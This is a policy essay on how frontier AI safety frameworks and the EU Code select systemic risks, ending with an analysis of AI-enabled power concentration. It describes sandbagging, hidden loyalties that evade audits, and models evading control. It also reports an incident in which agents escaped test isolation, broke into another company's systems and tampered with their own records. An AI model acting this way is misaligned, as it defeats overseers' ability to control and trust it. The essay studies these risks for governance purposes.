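Few companies explain their omissions. Cohere says it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous models because it considers the research on them methodologically immature. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't show how the risks they exclude fail to meet those criteria, which include being severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up over years can therefore qualify only if it can't be remedied.

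The evaluation is of limited use for judging whether a framework covers the omitted risks. Its criterion for known risks refers to broad surveys of the literature, but for chatbots it narrows these to four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A company that covers all four, and breaks loss of control into smaller parts, meets the basic requirement for justifying exclusions without mentioning power concentration or discrimination. Researchers have written about those two risks for years, so the criterion for unknown risks doesn't cover them either. A high score for coverage therefore mostly means that a framework covers the standard list well.

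The scores also measure published promises, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in a 2022 research paper but received no credit for it, because the framework SaferAI scored, version 2.2, made no such commitment. Anthropic has since replaced that version. The evaluators didn't examine companies' reports to the AI Office, so a zero in the table doesn't show that a company has breached Measure 2.1. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

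### An agent that schedules operations

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to schedule surgery in 20 operating theatres. The agent reads referral letters, ranks patients by urgency, books theatres, surgeons and intensive care beds, and messages patients. A manager approves the changes each morning.

An assessor who considered only the four specified risks would find little. The agent doesn't help anyone make a weapon, attack a computer system or manipulate a large population. For loss of control, the assessor would ask whether staff can override the agent and switch it off, which is a useful question. If they can, the assessment might end there.

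A HAZOP team would apply its guidewords to the act of booking an operation:

- **No booking.** The agent can't read a scanned letter and skips it, so a patient with a suspected tumour never joins the queue.
- **More bookings.** It schedules eight major operations on a day when intensive care has five free beds.
- **Less time.** It allows 90 minutes for a three-hour operation, and the overrun leaves no theatre for an emergency.
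- **Later.** It moves a fairly urgent patient back by a day each time someone more urgent arrives, and keeps doing so for seven weeks.

STPA would add a hazard that involves no fault in any single part. One of the agent's commands is to postpone a patient, which is dangerous if the patient's condition has just worsened. Nurses record the change promptly, but the agent reads the ward's records only at midnight. The manager could catch the error, but she sees 60 changes every morning in a summary that shows how fully the theatres are booked but not how ill the patients are. The patient then waits too long, even though the nurses, the agent and the manager have all done what the hospital asked.

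Most of these hazards would fail the capability test. Weaker models also misread scanned letters, for example, probably more often. A better candidate is the hospital's growing dependence on the agent. If the staff who used to plan surgery by hand have left, an outage could stop most operations, and it could affect many hospitals at once if they use the same model. A developer could argue that this risk doesn't come from the model's capability, since any software can fail. Critics could answer that hospitals would hand over this work only to a very capable model, so the capability creates the dependence. The Code doesn't settle this disagreement.

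The example also shows a limit of open search. Measure 2.1 applies to the developer of the underlying model, who is unlikely to know when one hospital's software updates its records. Under the Code's introductory clauses, signatories are asked to consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the software that others will build with the model. That might lead a developer to examine how its model allocates scarce medical care, but only the hospital and its software supplier could find the midnight update. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that developers often assess models early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built products on them.

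### Comparison, enforcement and discretion

A fixed list is much easier to enforce, because the AI Office can see at once when an evaluation is missing. With open-ended identification, if a signatory never considers hospitals' dependence on its model, the Office would have to show that a proper search would have found that risk. A shared list also lets officials compare companies' results and gives evaluators a reason to specialise. Developers can pool their methods, which the Code encourages, and a small company benefits from expertise it couldn't afford to assemble itself.

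Koessler and Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommend using lists of known risks to reduce blind spots but warn that such lists can mislead people into thinking they are complete. The framework scores are consistent with that worry, since companies do far better at covering familiar risks than at promising to look for others, but they don't prove that the list is the cause. SaferAI's researchers suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company with no list also might search no harder.

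Open search can find risks missing from the list, but it leaves the company to decide how hard to look and when to stop. Each additional risk means more testing and perhaps a delayed release, so the company has a commercial reason to stop early. Chemical plant operators have the same incentive, but an authority examines their accident scenarios, whereas the AI Office may receive only a description of the process a company used to reject a candidate risk. The public may learn even less, because the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "as necessary".

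Open-ended identification could also find too many hazards. The scheduling agent produced half a dozen from a single task, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the most serious hazards might be overlooked among the rest.

Keeping the fixed list as a minimum and making the open search easier to check would deal with much of this. Companies could send the AI Office a register of the candidate risks they rejected, with a line or two on which condition each failed. Officials could then ask why one developer regarded a risk as specific to advanced models while another did not. Companies may resist, since a written record that they dismissed a risk could look very bad after an accident. The Office's duty of confidentiality would ease that fear, though probably not in a case that reached court.

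## Asking whether a risk can be measured

One explanation for the standard list is that drafters include a risk when someone can test a model before release and show whether it has reached a particular level of dangerous capability. On this explanation, risks without such a test stay off the list, however serious they are. Even if this measurability explanation is correct, whether the lists should leave those risks out is a separate question.

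### What a test before release can show

Cyber offence suits this kind of test well. Evaluators can give a model a copy of a protected network and record whether it breaks in without help. If it does, the developer learns something about the danger before any customer uses the model.

Diffuse harm is much harder to test for. In the hypothetical case of the triage software that caused 400 deaths across 300 hospitals, the developer could have measured how often its model misjudged the urgency of invented patients. But the number of deaths would also depend on facts that a test of the model alone can't supply: how many hospitals bought the software, whether nurses checked its rankings and how crowded the emergency rooms were.

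Some harms appear too slowly for developers to measure them before releasing a model. Officials who let AI decide benefit claims may lose the skill over five years, and an evaluation lasting a few weeks wouldn't show it. Researchers also need a baseline. For chemical weapons, they can compare people who use a model with people who use a search engine. But there is no agreed figure for how much influence citizens normally have over their government, so anyone who claimed that AI had reduced it would first have to justify a baseline.

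*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measurement model, which uses observable evidence, such as test scores, to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, which people can't observe. The essay criticises frameworks because they assess one model at a time, and several models that each pass could still cause a catastrophe together. It also objects that the first version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". That wording left out indirect harm, such as devastation from an arms race that AI helps to start.

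### OpenAI's five criteria

The best documentary evidence for the measurability explanation is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025. OpenAI "tracks" some capabilities, which means that it measures them for each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
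- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: the harm could plausibly reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

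Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, described tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

OpenAI put five other areas into a second group, "research categories", where it promises to study the threat and develop better measurements. One of them is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had previously tracked. Nuclear weapons meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI said the expertise needed to build them is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk "outside a classified context". It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which bear on plausibility. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company moving a grave risk down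 its list largely because it couldn't test for it.

The other four research categories concern control over models. They include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires resources, and sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI said the threat models for some of these weren't yet mature enough for full tracking.

Persuasion is weaker evidence, because OpenAI didn't say it was impossible to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion and promised a scorecard rating the risk in every tracked category. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, pointing to its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions across society.

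Because a capability must meet all five criteria, it is often unclear which one excluded a risk. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to measure, but it might also fail the severity criterion, since OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage. Dropping the measurability criterion wouldn't necessarily add it to the list.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria, and Cohere gave a similar reason for its own exclusions.

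In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU law, while describing the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers all four systemic risks specified in the EU Code, including harmful manipulation, which the Code put on OpenAI's list before OpenAI had a test for it. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

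Then in August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early October 2026, so it isn't known whether it will keep the five criteria.

### What the public benchmarks cover

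A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets researchers compare models. If drafters chose which risks to list by whether they could be measured, we might expect the standard list to match the risks with the most benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort and count 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code names as sources of risk.

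About 56,000 questions tested for discriminatory bias, while only 31 tested offensive cyber skills and 17 tested knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons. The researchers found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, which are central to many loss-of-control scenarios. By this count, developers had far more material for measuring discriminatory bias, an omitted risk, than for measuring three of the four specified risks.

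Just 642 questions directly tested the fourth, harmful manipulation, counting those on persuasion and deception. Prandi and colleagues put its share at 88% of all questions because they also counted questions about bias and false statements as evidence on manipulation.

The count also leaves out much of what developers use. The researchers surveyed the benchmarks in five companies' public documents and found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, but they didn't include it among the six. The six are mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning, plus one large bias benchmark, BBQ, which accounts for 96% of the bias questions. So the figures describe popular public benchmarks and don't show that companies had only 17 questions about weapons. The AI classifier agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but a few errors could still change a total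 as small as 17 considerably.

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 more specialised benchmarks under the four specified risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items. They reworded each item and placed it in simulated work settings, then graded the answers, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of its average score, scores fell by 14 to 37 points and some models changed rank.

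Rankings can also change with the weight given to a model's general capability. The dashboard combines a safety score *s* and a capability score *c*, both out of 100, as *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ, where the user chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and a weaker model scores 65 and 30. The first model ranks as safer when *w* is 0, by 80 to 65, but the weaker model ranks as safer when *w* is 0.5, by about 67 to 57. Both weights are defensible, because a dangerous tendency matters more in a more capable model.

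These results show that researchers can produce a number for every specified risk, but the number may not be a good measure of how likely a catastrophe is. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the best evidence. Of the 21 dashboard users they surveyed, 20 felt they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

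### A laboratory trial of a listed risk

Biological weapons should be one of the easier risks to measure, since OpenAI tracks them and many researchers study them. The most direct public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus.

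Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

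Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is too uncertain to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

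The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooled all five tasks in the study, including two that were easier to complete than the full sequence. It estimated that AI help would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues conclude that models from mid-2025 gave a modest benefit but didn't substantially increase the number of novices who completed the work.

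Benchmarks alone would have been more alarming, because leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. Participants couldn't always get correct answers from the models or recognise wrong ones, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial didn't measure the full danger either, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the project from start to finish.

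The trial was also too slow to guide a release decision. It ran for eight weeks, about twice the twenty business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and two new models came out before it ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the tested models were from an older generation, so the results can't show that current models give novices only a little help.

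Tests can leave cyber risks unresolved too. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after early evaluations of its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out the "critical" level of cyber capability. The company tightened security while it was still evaluating the model. So developers sometimes act on a listed risk without a clear measurement, provided their tests give them enough reason to worry.

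### How well the explanation fits

The table places the main risks according to whether they are on the standard list and whether developers have established tests for them.

| | Established model tests | Tests missing, disputed or restricted by secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **On the standard list** | Cyber offence; biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control; nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation (EU only) |
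| **Omitted** | Discriminatory bias | Power concentration; gradual disempowerment; mass surveillance; infrastructure accidents |

If measurability determined what went on the list, every risk would be in the top left or bottom right. Six of the entries are, but nuclear weapons, loss of control, manipulation and bias are not.

A defender of the explanation could deal with the case of bias by using OpenAI's stricter meaning of "measurable". BBQ gives a model an ambiguous story and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Nobody can convert that score into an estimate of how many people would lose jobs or benefits, so the test doesn't closely track a severe harm. Audits of AI decisions track such harms more closely, but they often examine a particular use of a model rather than the model before release.

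The risk from biological weapons might not be measurable in this stricter sense either. Models did well on written biology tests, yet people who used them had little more success in the laboratory than people who didn't. If a weak link between a test and the eventual harm makes bias unmeasurable, it at least casts doubt on whether biological risk can be measured. Drafters can't have chosen the risks by counting tests, and no single standard of measurement produces the list they adopted.

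Loss of control is even harder to measure. OpenAI describes its tiers for this risk as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At the highest tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. A model at that tier might therefore pass a test because it has the ability the test was meant to detect. California and the EU listed loss of control anyway, along with nuclear weapons.

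Measurability explains OpenAI's choices much better than it explains the legal lists. Lawmakers must have had other reasons; severity is an obvious one, and custom may be another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the EU negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, and notes that the four specified risks are largely traditional concerns of AI safety.

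Even where the listed risks are the ones with tests, the tests may exist because of the list. Emmerson and colleagues began with the EU's four risks and looked for benchmarks to match, so their dashboard has no score for power concentration. OpenAI likewise promises to develop evaluations for its research categories. A risk that nobody lists may stay hard to measure partly because few people have a reason to build a test for it.

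### Whether unmeasurable risks should stay off the list

Some people might accept all this and still argue that drafters should list only risks that developers can measure. Their best argument is that if a listed risk can't be measured, every new model would need the strictest safeguards under a rule like OpenAI's, which treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out. The rule affects only a few models when a good test shows that most are clearly below the threshold, but a company without such a test could never rule the risk out.

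A regulator could avoid that result by deciding case by case, but then a release might depend on an official's opinion that the developer couldn't disprove. Companies might also choose whichever rough measure made their models look safest, and the dashboard's weights show that they could do so without falsifying anything. A bad measure could be worse than none if officials took it as evidence that the risk was under control.

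The first objection to the rule is that a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it. Applied consistently, the rule would also remove nuclear weapons and most of loss of control from the standard list, which few of its supporters would want. Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the higher levels of safety frameworks until better evaluation methods exist. Under that principle, when an activity might cause severe harm and scientists haven't agreed that it is safe, its proponents must show that it isn't harmful. That would shift much of the burden of uncertainty from the public to developers.

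Other industries already work with risks they can't test directly. Under the Seveso III Directive, operators describe possible tank explosions without having to cause one. Engineers understand tanks far better than anyone understands the political effects of AI, but the directive shows that a law can require scenarios and safeguards without requiring a test score.

The argument for exclusion is therefore persuasive only for rules that block a model's release once it reaches a given level, because applying them requires a way to tell whether the model has reached it. Duties to write scenarios, collect evidence or monitor customers' use don't require such a measurement, so drafters can include an unmeasurable risk in these duties even if they leave it out of the release rules.

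### Indicators from outside the model

For many diffuse harms, the useful measurements come from the places where people use AI. A hospital regulator could ask what share of emergency departments rely on the same model and how long each could work safely without it. A benefits agency could report how many refusals a person reviewed and how many of those they reversed. For power concentration, officials might look at who has access to the most capable models, especially before public release, and who can approve their use. Measures of how much users depend on AI could help detect gradual disempowerment.

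The EU Code allows such indicators, because it lets companies set criteria other than capability tiers for risks outside the four it specifies. For example, a developer might agree to stop adding hospitals once its model served 30% of a country's emergency departments, unless the hospitals had shown in a drill that they could cope with an outage. The 30% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but an auditor could check whether the developer had reached it.

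The main weakness of these indicators is timing. A developer can't know how many hospitals will rely on a model until it has sold the model to some. Staged release, which Kasirzadeh also recommends, would help. The developer would start with a small group of users and expand only if the evidence from each stage was acceptable. This works best for harms that grow with use and that people can still reverse early on. It would do little to stop a small group that needed only one copy of a model to seize power.

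Each developer also sees only its own figures. Suppose three companies' models each decide 20% of a country's benefit claims. None would reach a threshold of 50%, but together they would decide 60%, and they might share a flaw if the companies had trained them on similar data. Only a public body that collected figures from all three companies would notice. It would need the power to demand those figures and staff who could interpret them.

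## Assessing power concentration

Power concentration means that a small group uses its command of AI to gain lasting control over a state or economy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) covers the extreme case, in which one person or a handful of people use AI to take over a government, possibly in an established democracy.

### The power to refuse

The argument has four steps:

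1. Anyone who wants to seize a state, or to keep it after losing the right to govern, needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process them, and workers have to keep the power and the trains running.
2. Those people can refuse, delay or warn others, which limits what a leader can do.
3. AI that can do their work makes their refusal matter less.
4. A small group that commands the AI can then act with few willing helpers, or with none.

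Good historical evidence supports the first two steps. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government, but officials ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the chamber and voted against the decree within hours.

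These cases show that refusal can stop a power grab, but not how often it does. In Chile in 1973, most of the armed forces obeyed the coup leaders, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled for more than 16 years, though he still needed thousands of people to keep obeying him.

Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If AI reduced the number of people to 20, the chance would be about 82%. People influence one another, so a plot can unravel or gather support much faster than if they decided independently, but a smaller plot is still easier to keep secret.

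The third step is much less certain. Officials do much of their work on a computer, so AI could plausibly replace many of them. Replacing soldiers would take large numbers of reliable robots or autonomous weapons, and a group that lacked them would still need people to hold buildings and streets.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. In one, a head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that answers only to the leader. For example, a government could replace the 3,000 people who check voter registrations at an election agency with a model that follows the interior minister's instructions. If the minister had ordered the staff to strike off 400,000 voters without legal grounds, some would probably have refused or told a journalist. Whether the model refuses depends on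 how its developer trained it and whether the government can change that training.

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to work normally but covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. An executive at an AI developer could have such a loyalty built into a model that an army later buys, and the army's own tests might not reveal it. Davidson and colleagues also warn that such a model could pass its loyalty on to its successors once AI does most AI research. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside testers mostly missed narrow loyalties in small open models, while checks of the training data did better. This is far from showing that someone could hide a broad loyalty in a frontier model that hundreds of engineers work on.

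Those engineers are a safeguard, but AI is taking over more of their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. If fewer people examine what goes into each model, fewer could notice a hidden loyalty.

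Finally, a group could have exclusive access to advanced capabilities. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so for a time their leaders and any officials they work with can do things that nobody else can. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A group with sole use of such a workforce could use it for military planning, cyberattacks or persuading key decision-makers.

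These routes can also reinforce each other. For example, a developer with a large lead might win the contract to automate a defence ministry and then supply a model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive.

### Coups, monopolies and entrenched governments

"Power concentration" can mean several things. In a coup, a group takes control of the state by breaking its constitutional rules. If the group already holds office, political scientists call it a self-coup. In market concentration, a few companies hold most of the computing power, customers or revenue. An elected government can also entrench itself through steps that may each be lawful, weakening courts, rivals and the press until it can no longer lose an election.

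*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats military power grabs, including self-coups, separately from economic concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, combines power centralisation with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Its example is three large companies that gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government for surveillance. One expert estimated the losses to shareholders and creditors at between $100 million and $10 billion. Such losses may be a sensible measure of a company's collapse, but they could miss the harm from a successful coup, which might cost shareholders nothing.

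A developer should examine different facts for each kind of power concentration. For market concentration, it should look at market shares and whether customers can switch suppliers. For a coup, it should ask who can give the model orders, who can see those orders, and whether anyone can stop the model from carrying them out. For entrenchment, it should ask the same questions about the government departments that use the model, since each lawful step toward entrenchment becomes easier when no official has to agree to it. The EU Code's example covers "concentration of power" in general, so a company could assess its market share without examining the possibility of a coup.

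Economic power and military influence can be held separately. A company with 90% of a market might have no influence over the army, while a small supplier could have a great deal if its model ran the army's communications. But one kind of power can lead to another. Economic power can be used to gain political power, and a government that has entrenched itself may later stage a self-coup. People could also lose influence gradually without any group seizing power, but that is a separate risk, and the evidence for it is different.

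### Evidence and conjecture

The available figures on market concentration are largely inconclusive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the main foundation models. High costs probably keep most newcomers out. Frontier AI companies are investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues.

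But counting companies doesn't show how evenly they share the market. To measure this, competition authorities often square each company's percentage share and add up the results. Five companies with 20% each would score 2,000. If one had 80% and the other four had 5% each, the score would be 6,500. These works contain no reliable breakdown of AI computing power or revenue by company, and even a good one would be weak evidence about the risk of coups.

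AI companies have begun to write about the risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, rejects a future in which a few people control AI or receive most of its benefits. In April, OpenAI published five principles in which it warned that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could leave power with a small group of companies, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*. These statements show that OpenAI considers the risk plausible, but they are weak evidence of how large it is. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its preferred remedy, wide access to AI, because it sells that access.

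The paper by Chan and colleagues warns that rapid AI progress could severely erode checks on power. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which is notable because both are so close to the technology. But Tom Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper isn't independent confirmation of his earlier report.

There is no publicly known case of a group using AI to take over a country, or of a developer building a political loyalty into a released frontier model. We also don't know whether AI would obey a group that tried to take over. Chan and colleagues recount the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated with one another, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with their own records. Models that ignore their developer's limits might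 also disobey people attempting a coup. This makes a coup less likely to succeed, but an attempt would still be dangerous.

### Objections to the coup argument

**Rivals would stop any one group.** Several companies and states are developing advanced AI, and each has reasons to prevent the others from dominating. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones.

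A four-month lead could grow if AI begins to speed up AI research. How much it speeds up depends mainly on the return to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though with substantial uncertainty. The pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research, *r* stayed in that range, and nothing else held progress back.

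Suppose the leading company is working at ten times the normal pace, while a rival four months behind is working at the normal pace. By the time the rival reaches the leader's starting point, the leader has made what would be 40 months of progress at the normal pace. In practice, the rival would probably speed up as well, and a shortage of computing power might slow both. But the example shows why a small lead today isn't much reassurance about a period of very fast progress.

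Competition also protects against some routes to concentrated power better than others. It makes exclusive access to advanced AI harder to keep, but a foreign company can do little about a president who has replaced his own country's officials with loyal AI. His AI only has to be good enough to run the ministries, even if rivals have better models.

**Existing law applies to power concentration.** Coups are crimes, and constitutions limit what leaders may do. Competition law prohibits some abuses by dominant companies, but it generally doesn't forbid a company from becoming dominant by making a better product. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites the New Deal-era view that antitrust law should discipline concentrated private power as well as make markets efficient. It also proposes additional checks, including oversight bodies that can demand evidence and expiry dates on AI's authority to make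 decisions.

Legal limits work only if people enforce them. South Korea's Constitutional Court could remove Yoon from office in April 2025 because police and officials treated its ruling as binding. If loyal AI ran a ministry, it might not carry out a court's orders. The objection is strongest now, while officials still carry out those orders. Legislatures could use ordinary public law to require that a person approve certain orders, or that government AI follow the law even when a minister tells it otherwise, without changing the standard list.

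Illegitimate power is hard to define. A president who wins an election on a promise to automate the tax office may legitimately replace 5,000 officials with AI. Ordering the same AI to ignore a court judgment would plainly be illegitimate. Postponing an election by six months during a war is harder to judge, and a private AI company has no obvious authority to decide. If the company's model refused to help a lawful emergency government, the company would itself be exercising power over the state.

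*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests examining accountability, whether people can contest decisions, institutional limits, and who holds authority in practice. These criteria don't resolve the wartime case, but they allow a narrower rule that would require a developer to show that no small group could use its model to escape review by courts, legislatures and voters. An assessor could investigate that without deciding whether a particular government deserves to rule.

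According to the same work, concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Someone also has to explain how the group's influence would become harmful and why people couldn't correct it. Davidson and colleagues have an answer for coups, because the mechanisms they describe weaken the people who could otherwise correct the harm. A further argument is needed to show that large market shares would lead to catastrophe.

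**The standard list already covers the dangerous capabilities.** A group planning a coup might use cyberattacks or manipulation, both of which the EU Code specifies. SB 53 might also cover some hidden loyalties. A model that secretly served its developer while an army used it would arguably be evading its user's control, and this could meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk if more than 50 people died in a single incident.

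But most of the argument concerns models that do what their operators want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if some people controlled an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that faithfully pursued their goals, the result would be an unparalleled concentration of power. Such a model would pass a loss-of-control test because it obeys its operators.

Power concentration and loss of control may still be linked. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI with the means of seizing power, which would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. If so, work on preventing loss of control would reduce part of the danger, but not the part that comes from AI that stays loyal to the plotters.

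The safeguards also differ. A developer can reduce the risk of biological weapons by making its public model refuse dangerous requests and by restricting the unfiltered version to trusted staff. If those staff, or the executives above them, are planning a power grab, the restriction gives them exclusive access to the unfiltered version.

### The developer as judge in its own case

Under a safety framework, the developer usually writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether to proceed. This creates a conflict of interest for any risk, because delay costs the developer money. The conflict is worse for power concentration, because the developer's own leaders may be the people who would gain power. Employees writing an honest assessment might have to conclude that the chief executive, on whom their jobs depend, could misuse the model.

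The EU Code's capability test should make it hard for a company to dismiss power concentration, since exclusive access depends on having a more advanced model than anyone else, but the company still makes the initial judgement.

Anthropic has tried to build the ability to refuse into its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's request (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). This responds to the coup argument because it would give AI workers some of the discretion that human workers have had.

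*Claude's Constitution* applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also covers the models that power OpenAI's products. A model reserved for a company's own staff or a security agency could therefore fall outside such rules, although a hidden loyalty or exclusive access would be most dangerous there. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

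Anthropic can also change the rules. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for shaping the model that is neither binding nor a source of legal liability. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that its constitutional language may obscure who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because circumstances will change rapidly. That is reasonable for most of its contents, but a rule meant to restrain Anthropic's leaders is much less effective if they can quietly remove it.

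Even so, leaving developers out wouldn't work, since they hold the training data, the records of internal use and the models themselves. Some of their commitments would be open to outside checks if the company gave inspectors enough access:

| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Every model refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power | Test results for internal and government versions as well as public ones | A version the company doesn't disclose |
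| No model has a hidden loyalty | Training data, and records of who changed it | Data that someone designed to look harmless |
| No small group has sole use of the best model | Dates of first internal use, and lists of who has access | What users did before the inspection |
| Several people must approve sensitive uses | A random sample of approvals | An agreement among the people who approve |
| The rules don't change in secret | Dated copies held by an outside body | Changes to training that leave the written rules alone |

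Current reporting laws wouldn't provide most of this. Chan and colleagues find that these laws either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or placing outside auditors inside certain companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants. An on-site auditor at an AI company could compare the access records with what staff are doing, which someone reading a yearly report couldn't do.

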